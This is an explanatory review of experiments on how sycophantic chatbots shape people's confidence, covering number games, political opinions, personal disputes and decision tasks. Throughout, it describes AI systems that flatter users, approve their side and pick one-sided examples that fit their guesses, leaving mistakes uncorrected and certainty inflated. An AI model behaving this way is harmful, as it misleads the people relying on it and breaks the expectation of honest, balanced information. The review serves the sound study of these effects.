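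In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. After each image, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

In some cases, an expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five percentage points. In 78 of these, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. Final confidence averaged 3.87 in those cases, compared with 3.24 in 139 cases where the AI's estimate was further from the expert's first estimate.

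This is only weak evidence that agreement made the experts surer of their mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, and they compared final confidence instead of the change from the first session. The experts and the AI may also have agreed more often on images that looked straightforward, which the experts might have felt confident about anyway. But the experiment does show that an AI can falsely confirm a mistake without sycophancy, since this one made its estimates without seeing the experts' answers and still shared some of their errors.

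In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) showed mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own first diagnosis. People who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them.

These results measure confidence in the AI's advice, not how much surer participants became of their own diagnoses. Some of the preference may also be justified, because a clinician who is usually right has good reason to doubt an AI that contradicts them, especially if they know little about its accuracy.

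Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tracked right and wrong beliefs separately. They asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine learning programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic version. Before and after using each chatbot, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the sign for false statements, so that a positive score always meant the student leaned toward the right answer.

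The less sycophantic chatbot significantly improved the average score, but the sycophantic one did not. After adjustment for differences such as students' starting scores, the estimated gap between the two was 21.6 points, although it was much smaller among students who often used chatbots. The difference was mainly in how strongly students held their beliefs. The number of statements on which they leaned towards the right answer did not differ significantly.

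Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct. The less sycophantic chatbot moved wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the sycophantic one did not significantly change them. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but the students' ratings are better evidence that it leaves them uncorrected. Students were also no more likely to say that the sycophantic chatbot had made them more confident in their ideas than that the less sycophantic one had. With only 24 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in confidence.

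Both versions of the chatbot were also unusually well informed, because a separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them on. An equally frank chatbot without this help might recognise fewer mistakes.

Mistakes are harder to correct when people are confident in them. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covered 206 trials in which an AI disagreed with one of 27 participants. Each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjustment for whether the person and the AI were right. If agreement makes people surer of a mistake, it may make them less likely to accept a later correction, but the analysis can't establish this because the researchers didn't experimentally change anyone's confidence.

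### Agreement as a sign of a good model

People who don't know the right answers cannot directly check how accurate an AI is, but they can see how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use this agreement to judge its accuracy. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer to each of the first 20 questions, though not always the right one.

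Participants saw a model that agreed with the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions, and nobody told them which predictions were correct. They then answered 10 more questions with the model's help. How often the model had agreed with them earlier significantly affected how willing they were to follow it. In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 questions before continuing. Their reliance then depended mostly on its accuracy and no longer on its agreement with them.

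Using agreement to judge a model can be sensible. If someone is usually right when they feel confident, a model that often contradicts their confident answers is probably not very good. But Lu and Yin warn that people who are unaware of their own biases may rely too much on models that share those biases and too little on models that could correct them. The method also fails with a sycophantic chatbot, which echoes its users and so appears reliable however inaccurate it is.

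A model can also look better when it makes the kinds of mistakes people make. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people rated decision aids with human-like errors as more accurate and useful than aids that made the opposite kind of errors. When the comparison was with aids that made random errors, only the difference in perceived predictability was statistically significant.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found less evidence that agreement builds reliance. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. In the first part, an algorithm matched each participant's initial prediction on one, five or nine of ten difficult cases. In the second part, the amount of earlier agreement had almost no effect on how often participants' predictions matched the algorithm's.

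This does not necessarily contradict Lu and Yin. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases that people were unsure about, where their own opinions were a poor test of the algorithm. They also told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them another reason to trust it.

Fogliato and colleagues report that participants made more confident predictions after more agreement, but only if they had not learned the actual outcomes during the first part of the study. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that agreement matters more when people have no better way to judge their performance.

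In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after each question adjusted how much they relied on a language model to match its accuracy within a few rounds. People outside experiments may seldom get such feedback, because they often ask chatbots about things they do not know, and some historical or political questions never get a definite answer.

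### When people adopt the AI's answer

People often ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this in three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in the combined analysis. They call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender." When the AI supplies an answer instead of confirming one the person already has, accuracy can change along with confidence.

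Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. On each question, participants could consult a version of ChatGPT with hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

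The first experiment included 359 people in a laboratory, 238 of whom had access to the AI. Those 238 consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

People without AI access answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. With access, they answered 71.0% correctly when the AI was set to be right, 25 percentage points higher, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, 14 points lower. The figures for people with access include questions on which they chose not to use the AI.

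Participants rated their overall confidence once, after finishing the test. The average was 77.0% in the group with AI access and 65.3% in the group without it, so the 11.7-point difference does not measure how any person's confidence changed. Because the rating covered the whole test, it is closer to an estimate of one's own performance than to confidence in a particular answer.

Shaw and Nave also could not tell how confident people were on the questions where the AI misled them. They could only test whether people who had met more faulty answers were less confident overall. Judging by the difference in accuracy, each additional question with a faulty AI answer lowered the average score by about 5.6 points. The estimated drop in confidence was 1.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

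The second experiment, with 485 people, tested the effect of a 30-second time limit. Among people who consulted the AI at least twice and had no time limit, accuracy was 80.0% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With the limit, these figures fell to 71.3% and 12.1%. Everyone had AI access on all but one question and gave only an overall confidence rating, so this experiment could not compare confidence with and without AI.

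The third experiment provides the best evidence about confidence because its 450 participants rated how sure they were of every answer. Each person answered one randomly placed question without AI access. Confidence averaged 77.5% on that question and 82.2% on the others. When people had AI access, their confidence did not differ significantly between questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong, so the table uses the 82.2% average for both and compares it with accuracy.

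| Type of question | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI access | 77.5% | 52.7% | 25 points |
| AI access, AI right | About 82% | 74.4% | 8 points |
| AI access, AI wrong | About 82% | 37.7% | 45 points |

People were about as confident when the AI was set to mislead them as when it was set to help, although they were only half as likely to be right. Averaged over both kinds of question, AI access raised confidence and accuracy by similar amounts, so overconfidence was about 26 points with access and 25 without. If the AI had been right more than half the time and confidence had stayed the same, access would have reduced overconfidence on average.

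In the first experiment, overconfidence appears to have grown more, from about 20 points to 26, if half of the AI's answers were wrong. But those figures come from comparing an overall rating with accuracy, and the two experiments used different comparison groups. The familiar 12-point rise in confidence therefore doesn't mean that overconfidence rose by 12 points.

More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be right. On questions with AI access in the third experiment, a 10-point increase in confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer. Half of the participants were paid for correct answers and got immediate feedback on each answer. When they asked the AI for an answer and it was faulty, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, but their confidence did not change significantly.

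*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people who received an AI's predictions were slightly more confident on average than people who worked alone. Adding explanations to the predictions did not raise confidence further. Unlike Shaw and Nave's chatbot, this AI did not hold a conversation.

Some of the confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments may have come from the AI confirming what people already believed. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, so someone who already believed the ball cost 10 cents would have seen the AI give the same answer. Shaw and Nave did not record what people thought before they consulted the AI. Asking for a first answer would separate the two effects, but it might also change how people use the AI, since they would have to think about the question before seeing its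 reply.

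## How one-sided examples make a wrong guess feel proven

A chatbot can make someone more confident in a wrong idea without saying anything false, by giving true examples that fit the idea and leaving out the ones that don't. Batista and Griffiths modeled this mathematically and tested the model with the number game described earlier.

### Testing a guess with examples that fit it

The number game is a version of the 2-4-6 task, which Wason introduced in *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). Wason told 29 young adults that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. They proposed other sequences, and the experimenter said whether each one fit the rule. Someone who suspected "increasing by 2" would typically try sequences such as 6-8-10 and hear yes every time. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so these answers could never show that the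 guess was too narrow.

Only six of the 29 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gives the same task to language models, people who tried more sequences that did not fit their guess tended to find the rule sooner and more often.

Wason thought that people were looking for confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this behaviour a positive test strategy, which means testing an idea on cases where one expects it to hold. They argue that this is often sensible because a positive test can sometimes fail, depending on how the guess relates to the truth. The table uses their examples for someone who guesses "increasing by 2".

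| True rule | Problem with the guess | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Too narrow | 2-4-7, which breaks the guess but gets a yes |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1-3-5, which fits the guess but gets a no |
| Any three even numbers | Too narrow in some ways and too broad in others | Either 4-6-2, which gets a yes, or 1-3-5, which gets a no |

Positive tests expose the mistake in the second and third rows but not in the first, which is the situation Wason deliberately set up.

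Positive tests are also efficient when someone is trying to explain something uncommon. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out 100 people, 60 of whom have it. The doctor has a 40% chance of finding a mistake by examining someone the rule picked out, but only about a 4% chance by examining someone else, because the 40 missed cases are spread among 900 people.

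Klayman and Ha describe a variation on Wason's task by Tweney and colleagues (1980), in which the experimenter called sequences "DAX" if they fitted the rule and "MED" if they didn't, instead of answering yes or no. People treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for examples of each. They did much better, even though they ran fewer tests that they expected to fail, which suggests that positive testing was not what held people back.

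Batista and Griffiths used the rule in the last row of the table, any three even numbers. A player who guessed "increasing by 2" could have discovered the mistake by proposing 1-3-5, which fits the guess but not the rule. But in their game the chatbot chose the sequences, and one version of it had instructions to choose only those that fitted both the player's guess and the true rule. This ruled out positive tests that could fail, such as 1-3-5.

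The same thing can happen outside a game. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials in particular work, when any visual advertising would. The manufacturer will never discover this by running more commercials, because they all succeed. Asking a chatbot for examples of successful television campaigns won't help either, even if every example is real.

### A chatbot that draws its examples from the user's guess

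The model has four steps:

1. The user sees some first data, such as 2-4-6, and gives each possible rule a probability.
2. The user picks one rule as a guess. The more probable a rule seems to them, the more likely they are to pick it.
3. The user tells the chatbot the guess, and the chatbot draws an example at random from the cases that the guess allows.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule as if the example had come from the world.

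The user does the calculation perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. Their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot ignored their guess when it chose the example. A later section covers simulations of long conversations that include users who suspect the chatbot takes their guesses into account.

If the chatbot ignored the guess and drew examples from the true rule, the user's belief would eventually settle on that rule, provided they had considered it. Batista and Griffiths prove that when the chatbot draws from the guess instead, the average belief across many users does not change. Users pick guesses in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot draws from those guesses, so the mix of examples users see is the mix their beliefs already predicted, whatever the true rule is. But each user keeps seeing examples from one guess and becomes increasingly confident in it.

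To see how both can be true, suppose there are only two possible rules. The narrow one allows 10 number triples, and the wide one allows 100, including those 10. After seeing the first data, every user thinks the narrow rule has a 30% chance of being correct, so three in ten users guess it.

In a random draw from the narrow rule, each triple that fits the rule has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked. For the wide rule, the chance is 1 in 100. A triple that fits both rules is therefore 10 times as likely under the narrow rule, so seeing one multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by 10. After a single triple, a user who guessed the narrow rule goes from 30% confidence (odds of 3 to 7) to 81% (odds of 30 to 7).

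Users who guessed the wide rule see random triples from that rule instead. Nine in ten of these don't fit the narrow rule, and one such triple refutes it. The table shows the average belief in the narrow rule if users keep their first guess.

| Triples seen | Users who guessed the narrow rule | Users who guessed the wide rule | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 81% | 8% | 30% |
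| 2 | 98% | 1% | 30% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 30% |

After three triples, almost every user is certain of whichever rule they guessed. The average is still 30% because the chatbot's triples give them no information about which rule is true.

This leaves users badly calibrated. Suppose the narrow rule is correct in 30% of games, exactly as users believed at the start. Someone who guesses the narrow rule sees three confirming triples in every game and ends up 99.8% confident, but is still right only 30% of the time, so they are overconfident by about 70 points. Their confidence also doesn't help distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, because it is the same in both cases.

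If the chatbot had drawn its triples from the true rule, a user who saw three confirming triples would have been right to be 99.8% confident. When the wide rule is true, each triple drawn this way has a 90% chance of refuting the narrow guess, so all three would fit the guess only once in 1,000 games. The user sees the same triples and does the same calculation when the chatbot draws from the guess instead, but each confirming triple then has a likelihood ratio of 1 rather than 10.

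Including some unbiased examples helps a lot. A chatbot might draw from the guess half the time and from the true rule the other half. If the wide rule is true, each triple then has a 45% chance of refuting the narrow guess, so three triples refute it about 83% of the time. Users who see only confirming triples are still too confident, at 99.8%, but they are right 72% of the time instead of 30%.

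### Why a few examples can be so convincing

The factor of 10 in this example assumes that users see each triple as a random draw from the true rule. Under that assumption, every example that fits both a narrow rule and a wide one makes the narrow rule more probable relative to the wide one. People seem to reason this way in some settings. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people numbers that a computer program supposedly accepted and asked which other numbers it would accept. After seeing only the number 16, people were unsure about most numbers. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted only powers of two.

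Those four numbers are also all even, but there are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only six powers of two, not counting 1. Each example therefore favours powers of two over even numbers by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour them by about 4,800 to 1. The conclusion was reasonable because the instructions described the examples as random, but it would not have been if someone had chosen them to fit a guess.

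People who don't see examples as random draws should learn much less from them. If someone thinks a rule merely allows an example and had no part in producing it, then an example that fits two rules is no evidence for one over the other. In two experiments, Navarro, Dry and Lee found in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* that most people fall between these two views, though individuals differed widely. They suggest that people may treat only some of their observations as new evidence. In the worked example, a user who counted just one of the three triples would be 81% confident in the narrow rule, and a user who counted none would stay at 30%.

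The model therefore says how confident a trusting user would become, which may be much more confident than real people do.

### The experiment with five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths gave each player one of five versions of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Players first rated their confidence after seeing 2-4-6 and last rated it after seeing two more sequences chosen by the chatbot, so the change in confidence reflects only those two sequences.

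Four of the five chatbots were the default, confirming, contradicting and random-sequence ones described earlier. If a player guessed "increases by 2", the contradicting chatbot might show 2-8-14. The fifth, an "agreeable" chatbot, had instructions to praise the player's thinking enthusiastically, but none about which sequences to show.

Another language model marked each final guess as right or wrong. "Even numbers" counted as correct, while "even numbers increasing by 2" and "any three numbers" did not. The table shows which differences between the groups were statistically significant.

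| Chatbots compared | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming and contradicting | 8.4% and 14.1%, not a significant difference | +9.5 and −20.6 points, significant |
| Default and contradicting | 5.9% and 14.1%, significant in a one-sided test | +5.4 and −20.6 points, significant |
| Default and confirming | 5.9% and 8.4%, not significant | +5.4 and +9.5 points, not significant |
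| Default and random | 5.9% and 29.5%, significant | +5.4 and −56.8 points, significant |

The results for confidence are much clearer than those for discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that players would find the rule less often with the confirming chatbot than with the contradicting one, but with about 100 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between the default and contradicting chatbots was only just significant. Random sequences produced the only large improvement in discovery.

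Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved like the confirming one. They tested for both difference and equivalence, and the two chatbots passed the equivalence test. But for discovery, that test allowed a gap of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's discovery rate. It can rule out a large difference but not a moderate one.

Players with the agreeable chatbot found the rule 11.8% of the time, more often than players with the default or confirming chatbot, though again the groups were small. This suggests that praise by itself wasn't what kept people from finding the rule. The game wasn't designed to separate the effects of praise from those of one-sided evidence. The experiments on political conversations in the next section do this more directly.

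Contradiction led players to the rule only about half as often as random sequences did. In the worked example, a chatbot that always contradicted the narrow guess would refute it every time, while a random triple would do so 90% of the time. But a player who learns that a guess is wrong still doesn't know what to believe instead. Someone who has seen 2-4-6 and 2-8-14 can give up "increases by 2" and move to "evenly spaced even numbers", which is also wrong. A random sequence such as 40-6-18 would rule out both guesses at once, along with every other rule that requires the numbers to increase.

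### Confidence that should have fallen

The earlier comparison of baselines showed that most of the differences in confidence come from people who became less sure, and this is also true of players who never found the rule. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one, so the rise accounts for about 40% of the gap between the two groups.

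The rises may have been small partly because players had little room to become more confident. The random group's average confidence fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at about 57% or higher. Everyone had seen the same first sequence, so the other groups probably started at a similar level. If so, the default chatbot's players ended with an average confidence above 60%, although only about 6% of them were right.

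They were therefore overconfident by more than 50 points, and most of this probably came from their first guess, before the chatbot had chosen any sequences. The default chatbot added a little to their overconfidence but, more importantly, failed to correct it. Naveed and Fain saw something similar in policy discussions, where the default chatbot's users differed from the objective chatbot's users mainly in how rarely they became less certain.

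Players who saw random sequences may also have been miscalibrated. If their average confidence started at 80%, it ended at about 23%. That would make them slightly underconfident, since 29.5% of them were right.

The model also doesn't match what the experiment measured, because it describes belief in one particular guess, while players rated whatever guess they held at the time. Suppose a player is 80% sure of "increases by 2", sees 40-6-18, and switches to "even numbers" with 40% confidence. The experiment records a 40-point fall in confidence, even though the player has just found the right answer. Their belief in the original guess has fallen by the full 80 points. Recorded rises in confidence have a similar problem, because a player who swaps one wrong guess for another and feels surer of the second has not become more confident in the first.

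The unequal dropout matters less than it might. Even if the 16% of the random group who gave no final rating had kept the same confidence, the group's confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points on average. If they left because they were confused, the true fall may have been larger than recorded.

The stakes were also low. Players earned $1.10 for a task that typically took five and a half minutes, and they had no reason to care whether the rule was about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths point out that people hold political and social beliefs more firmly, which could make them harder to shift. They also suggest that the effect could be stronger on such topics, because developers train models heavily to avoid offending people.

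### Whether people allow for what they don't see

The model depends on users treating chosen examples as if they were random. Economists call this selection neglect and have tested it in experiments where they control exactly what people see. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), a computer chose what to show each person based on their first guess, as the confirming chatbot does.

Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If they guessed above, the computer showed them all the remaining numbers over 100, and added lower ones only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before they started.

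Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers must both be below 100, which makes them 70 on average. The best estimate of the average for all six is therefore 110. People in a comparison group saw each missing number as an approximate value, either 70 or 130, so they had the same information without having to work it out.

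Final estimates in the first group leaned clearly towards the first guess. Among participants whose method was consistent enough to identify, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. A short reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see reduced the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could make the correction but hadn't thought of it. Neglect also increased when Enke made the calculation more complicated, even though the missing numbers were just as easy to infer.

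Enke measured estimates but not confidence, while *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) measured both. Participants guessed whether 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls in an urn were red. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed every red one but only about one in ten of the blue. The three possibilities were equally likely, so 60% should have been the right answer about a third of the time.

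| What participants knew | How often they guessed 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule for hiding balls | 31.3% |
| That some balls were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% |

Knowing the rule solved the problem, but a general warning hardly helped. Confidence rose over the ten rounds in all three groups and did not differ significantly between them. People working from a misleading sample felt as sure as those who knew how to correct for it. Many of them had seen samples almost entirely red, even though they knew no urn was more than 60% red.

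In Enke's experiment, people who knew the rule often neglected it anyway, possibly because they had more to calculate. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect among people in an investment game who could learn from other investors' results.

Chatbot users are probably in a similar position to the second or third group in the urn experiment. They may have heard that chatbots tend to agree with people, but they can't see what a chatbot left out or how it chose what to include. They also do some of the selecting themselves. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky (2025), who found that people often search for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" when they want to know about caffeine's effects in general. People didn't recognise these searches as one-sided or correct for them.

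### When one-sided advice still improves decisions

The number game is an extreme case, because the sequences were the only evidence players had. A chatbot helping with a real decision usually knows things the user doesn't, and some of what it says may count against the user's view. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether such information makes up for the one-sidedness. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with a default chatbot, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or went straight to the final decision.

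The default chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the gap would grow.

One-sidedness still had an effect. The more sycophantic chatbot did significantly less to bring people's choices together, and its users' choices were about as far apart as those of people who had no chat. This fits the half-biased chatbot in the worked example, which catches most mistakes even though it favours the user's guess. But in most real decisions, an opposing argument weakens a view without refuting it.

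On tasks with a right answer, the default chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and raised people's confidence that they had made the best decision by 0.14. At least part of the extra confidence was justified, because people were making better decisions. But the similar numbers don't show that calibration stayed the same, because accuracy and confidence were measured on different scales. Confidence also rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks that depended on personal preferences, which had no right answer.

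Batista and Griffiths had no group that played without a chatbot, so their experiment can't show whether the default chatbot left people worse off than they would have been alone. Conlon and Schwardmann did have such a group, and on average the default chatbot's users did better than that group. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot had useful things to say besides examples that fitted the user's view. The danger is greatest when someone has only a hunch and relies on the chatbot for all the evidence.

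## Certainty in opinions and personal disputes

People also ask chatbots questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether a government should restrict guns or whether they owe a friend an apology. Sycophantic chatbots can make people more certain of these views too, although researchers cannot score the increase as overconfidence.

### What people become certain of

An opinion usually rests partly on checkable facts. A person who wants to ban single-use plastics probably has beliefs about how much of it reaches the sea and what would replace it. If a chatbot makes them too confident in those beliefs, they are overconfident in the usual sense, but researchers who ask only about the ban will not detect it.

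It also matters whether people become surer of their initial view or their final one. Conlon and Schwardmann measured both. In one of their tasks, people chose how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They then rated how sure they were that this amount was within 10 cents of the best choice for them, and how sure they were about whether the best amount was above or below $1.50.

On tasks that depended on personal preferences, the default chatbot raised people's certainty about their final choice by 0.12 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one raised it by 0.19. Across all tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot also polarized people who had first leaned in opposite directions. The gap in how sure they were that the best choice lay on one side rather than the other grew by 0.12 standard deviations, but their choices were no further apart than without a chat.

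The default chatbot did not widen this gap. Its users became surer of what they chose, but not that their first leaning had been right, so some of them may simply have settled on an answer. A study that measures only how sure people are of their current opinion cannot separate these two kinds of certainty.

### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. They measured certainty and extremity, or how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale. The two can differ, because someone can be sure that they only mildly favour a policy.

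In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their perspective, and another with a chatbot instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other views. A third group discussed gun control with the default chatbot, and a control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation.

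The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even in each experiment. The sycophantic chatbot took each user's side, so its support did not indicate which side had the better arguments.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The changes were modest, but they came from one short conversation about issues on which many people have held firm views for years.

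The disagreeable chatbot's effect on certainty is less clear. Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that the chatbot lowered both extremity and certainty, but Iyer mentions only the fall in extremity. The evidence that agreement raises certainty is therefore more specific than the evidence that disagreement lowers it.

The 2.28-point fall is relative to the control group, and the two increases probably are as well. But the control group talked about pets instead of gun control, so these differences include any effect of simply discussing gun control.

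The default chatbot is more useful for that purpose, since its users did discuss the topic. Iyer reports that it did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. This suggests that discussing politics with an AI does not push people towards the extremes unless the AI is unusually agreeable. Whether the discussion alone makes people more certain remains unclear.

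Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. There is better reason to call this increase unjustified, because a brief chat about politics does not make people more intelligent. If their ratings were accurate beforehand, they were too high afterwards. However, people who had underrated themselves could have ended up closer to the truth.

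People did not seem to discount the sycophantic chatbots' support for their views. They saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

### Facts or validation

A sycophantic chatbot can support an opinion by offering facts that favour the user's side, or by calling the user's view sensible and thoughtful without adding any information. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues tested these separately. Some of its 1,183 participants talked to sycophantic or disagreeable chatbots that gave facts, while others talked to chatbots that validated or challenged them without giving any. The experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, so the results do not depend on one company's model.

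When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that presenting facts one-sidedly drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This fits the model by Batista and Griffiths, in which examples chosen to match a person's guess make them surer of it without any praise. So a developer who removed the compliments from a chatbot might make it less pleasant to use but leave most of its influence on opinions in place.

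One of the two chatbots that gave facts supported people's opinions and the other opposed them, so the difference between them combines the effects of supporting and opposing facts. If opposing facts caused most of the difference, the result would be better evidence about how to moderate an opinion than about how sycophancy strengthens one. The lack of a difference between the other two chatbots also does not rule out an effect of validation. The effects in the first experiment were only a few points, and this experiment could have missed a smaller one.

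Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in people's decisions. They rated each conversation on what share of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, how much it agreed with the user and how much it flattered them. The share of supporting arguments best predicted whether the conversation would keep people near their first leaning, and flattery was the weakest predictor. But they did not vary these features separately, so a chatbot that flattered more may also have differed in other ways.

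Enjoyment still matters, because it affects which chatbots people return to. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most people who could choose between response styles also preferred the sycophantic one, because it made them feel understood and not because they thought its advice was better. Validation may therefore affect people's certainty indirectly, by bringing them back to a chatbot that gives them one-sided facts.

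### Being in the right

Facts are harder to separate from validation in personal disputes. A chatbot can look up statistics about gun control, but all its information about an argument between two flatmates usually comes from one of them. Its reply mostly adds a judgment about who was right and a choice of which details to discuss.

Cheng and colleagues studied personal disputes in three experiments with 2,405 people. They published two of the experiments in an early version in 2025 and all three in *Science* in March 2026. In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes based on posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. Participants read a reply that either approved of what they had done or said it was wrong. They then wrote a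 message to the other person in the dispute and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so these results are closer to ordinary use than those from a chatbot instructed to agree with everything.

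Cheng and colleagues report the differences between the groups both in points and as percentages of the critical group's average, so readers can calculate the approximate averages.

| Experiment | People | In the right, after criticism | In the right, after approval | Difference | Difference in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in two styles | 804 | About 3.3 | About 5.3 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
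| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | About 3.6 | About 5.1 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | About 4.2 | About 5.2 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People who received approval rated themselves slightly above 5 in all three experiments. The difference was smaller in the live chats mainly because people there rated themselves higher after criticism. People may defend their own behaviour more firmly than that of a character they are asked to play, or the live-chat participants may have behaved better than the people in the Reddit posts.

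These experiments lacked a group that received no reply. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply as a baseline but found that people often took it as approval. A user who asks for help with a quarrel and gets practical suggestions may take them as a sign that they did nothing wrong. A group that got no reply would avoid this problem.

The effect did not depend much on how the reply sounded or where people thought it came from. In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like, but the style made no significant difference to how strongly people believed they were in the right. In the second, people trusted a reply more and rated it more highly if they believed a person had written it, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute about as much when they believed an AI had written it.

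Whether the adviser seemed objective mattered more. People who saw it as more objective were more influenced by its approval. This is a problem because participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective," "fair" or "honest," and people in the political experiments tended to do the same.

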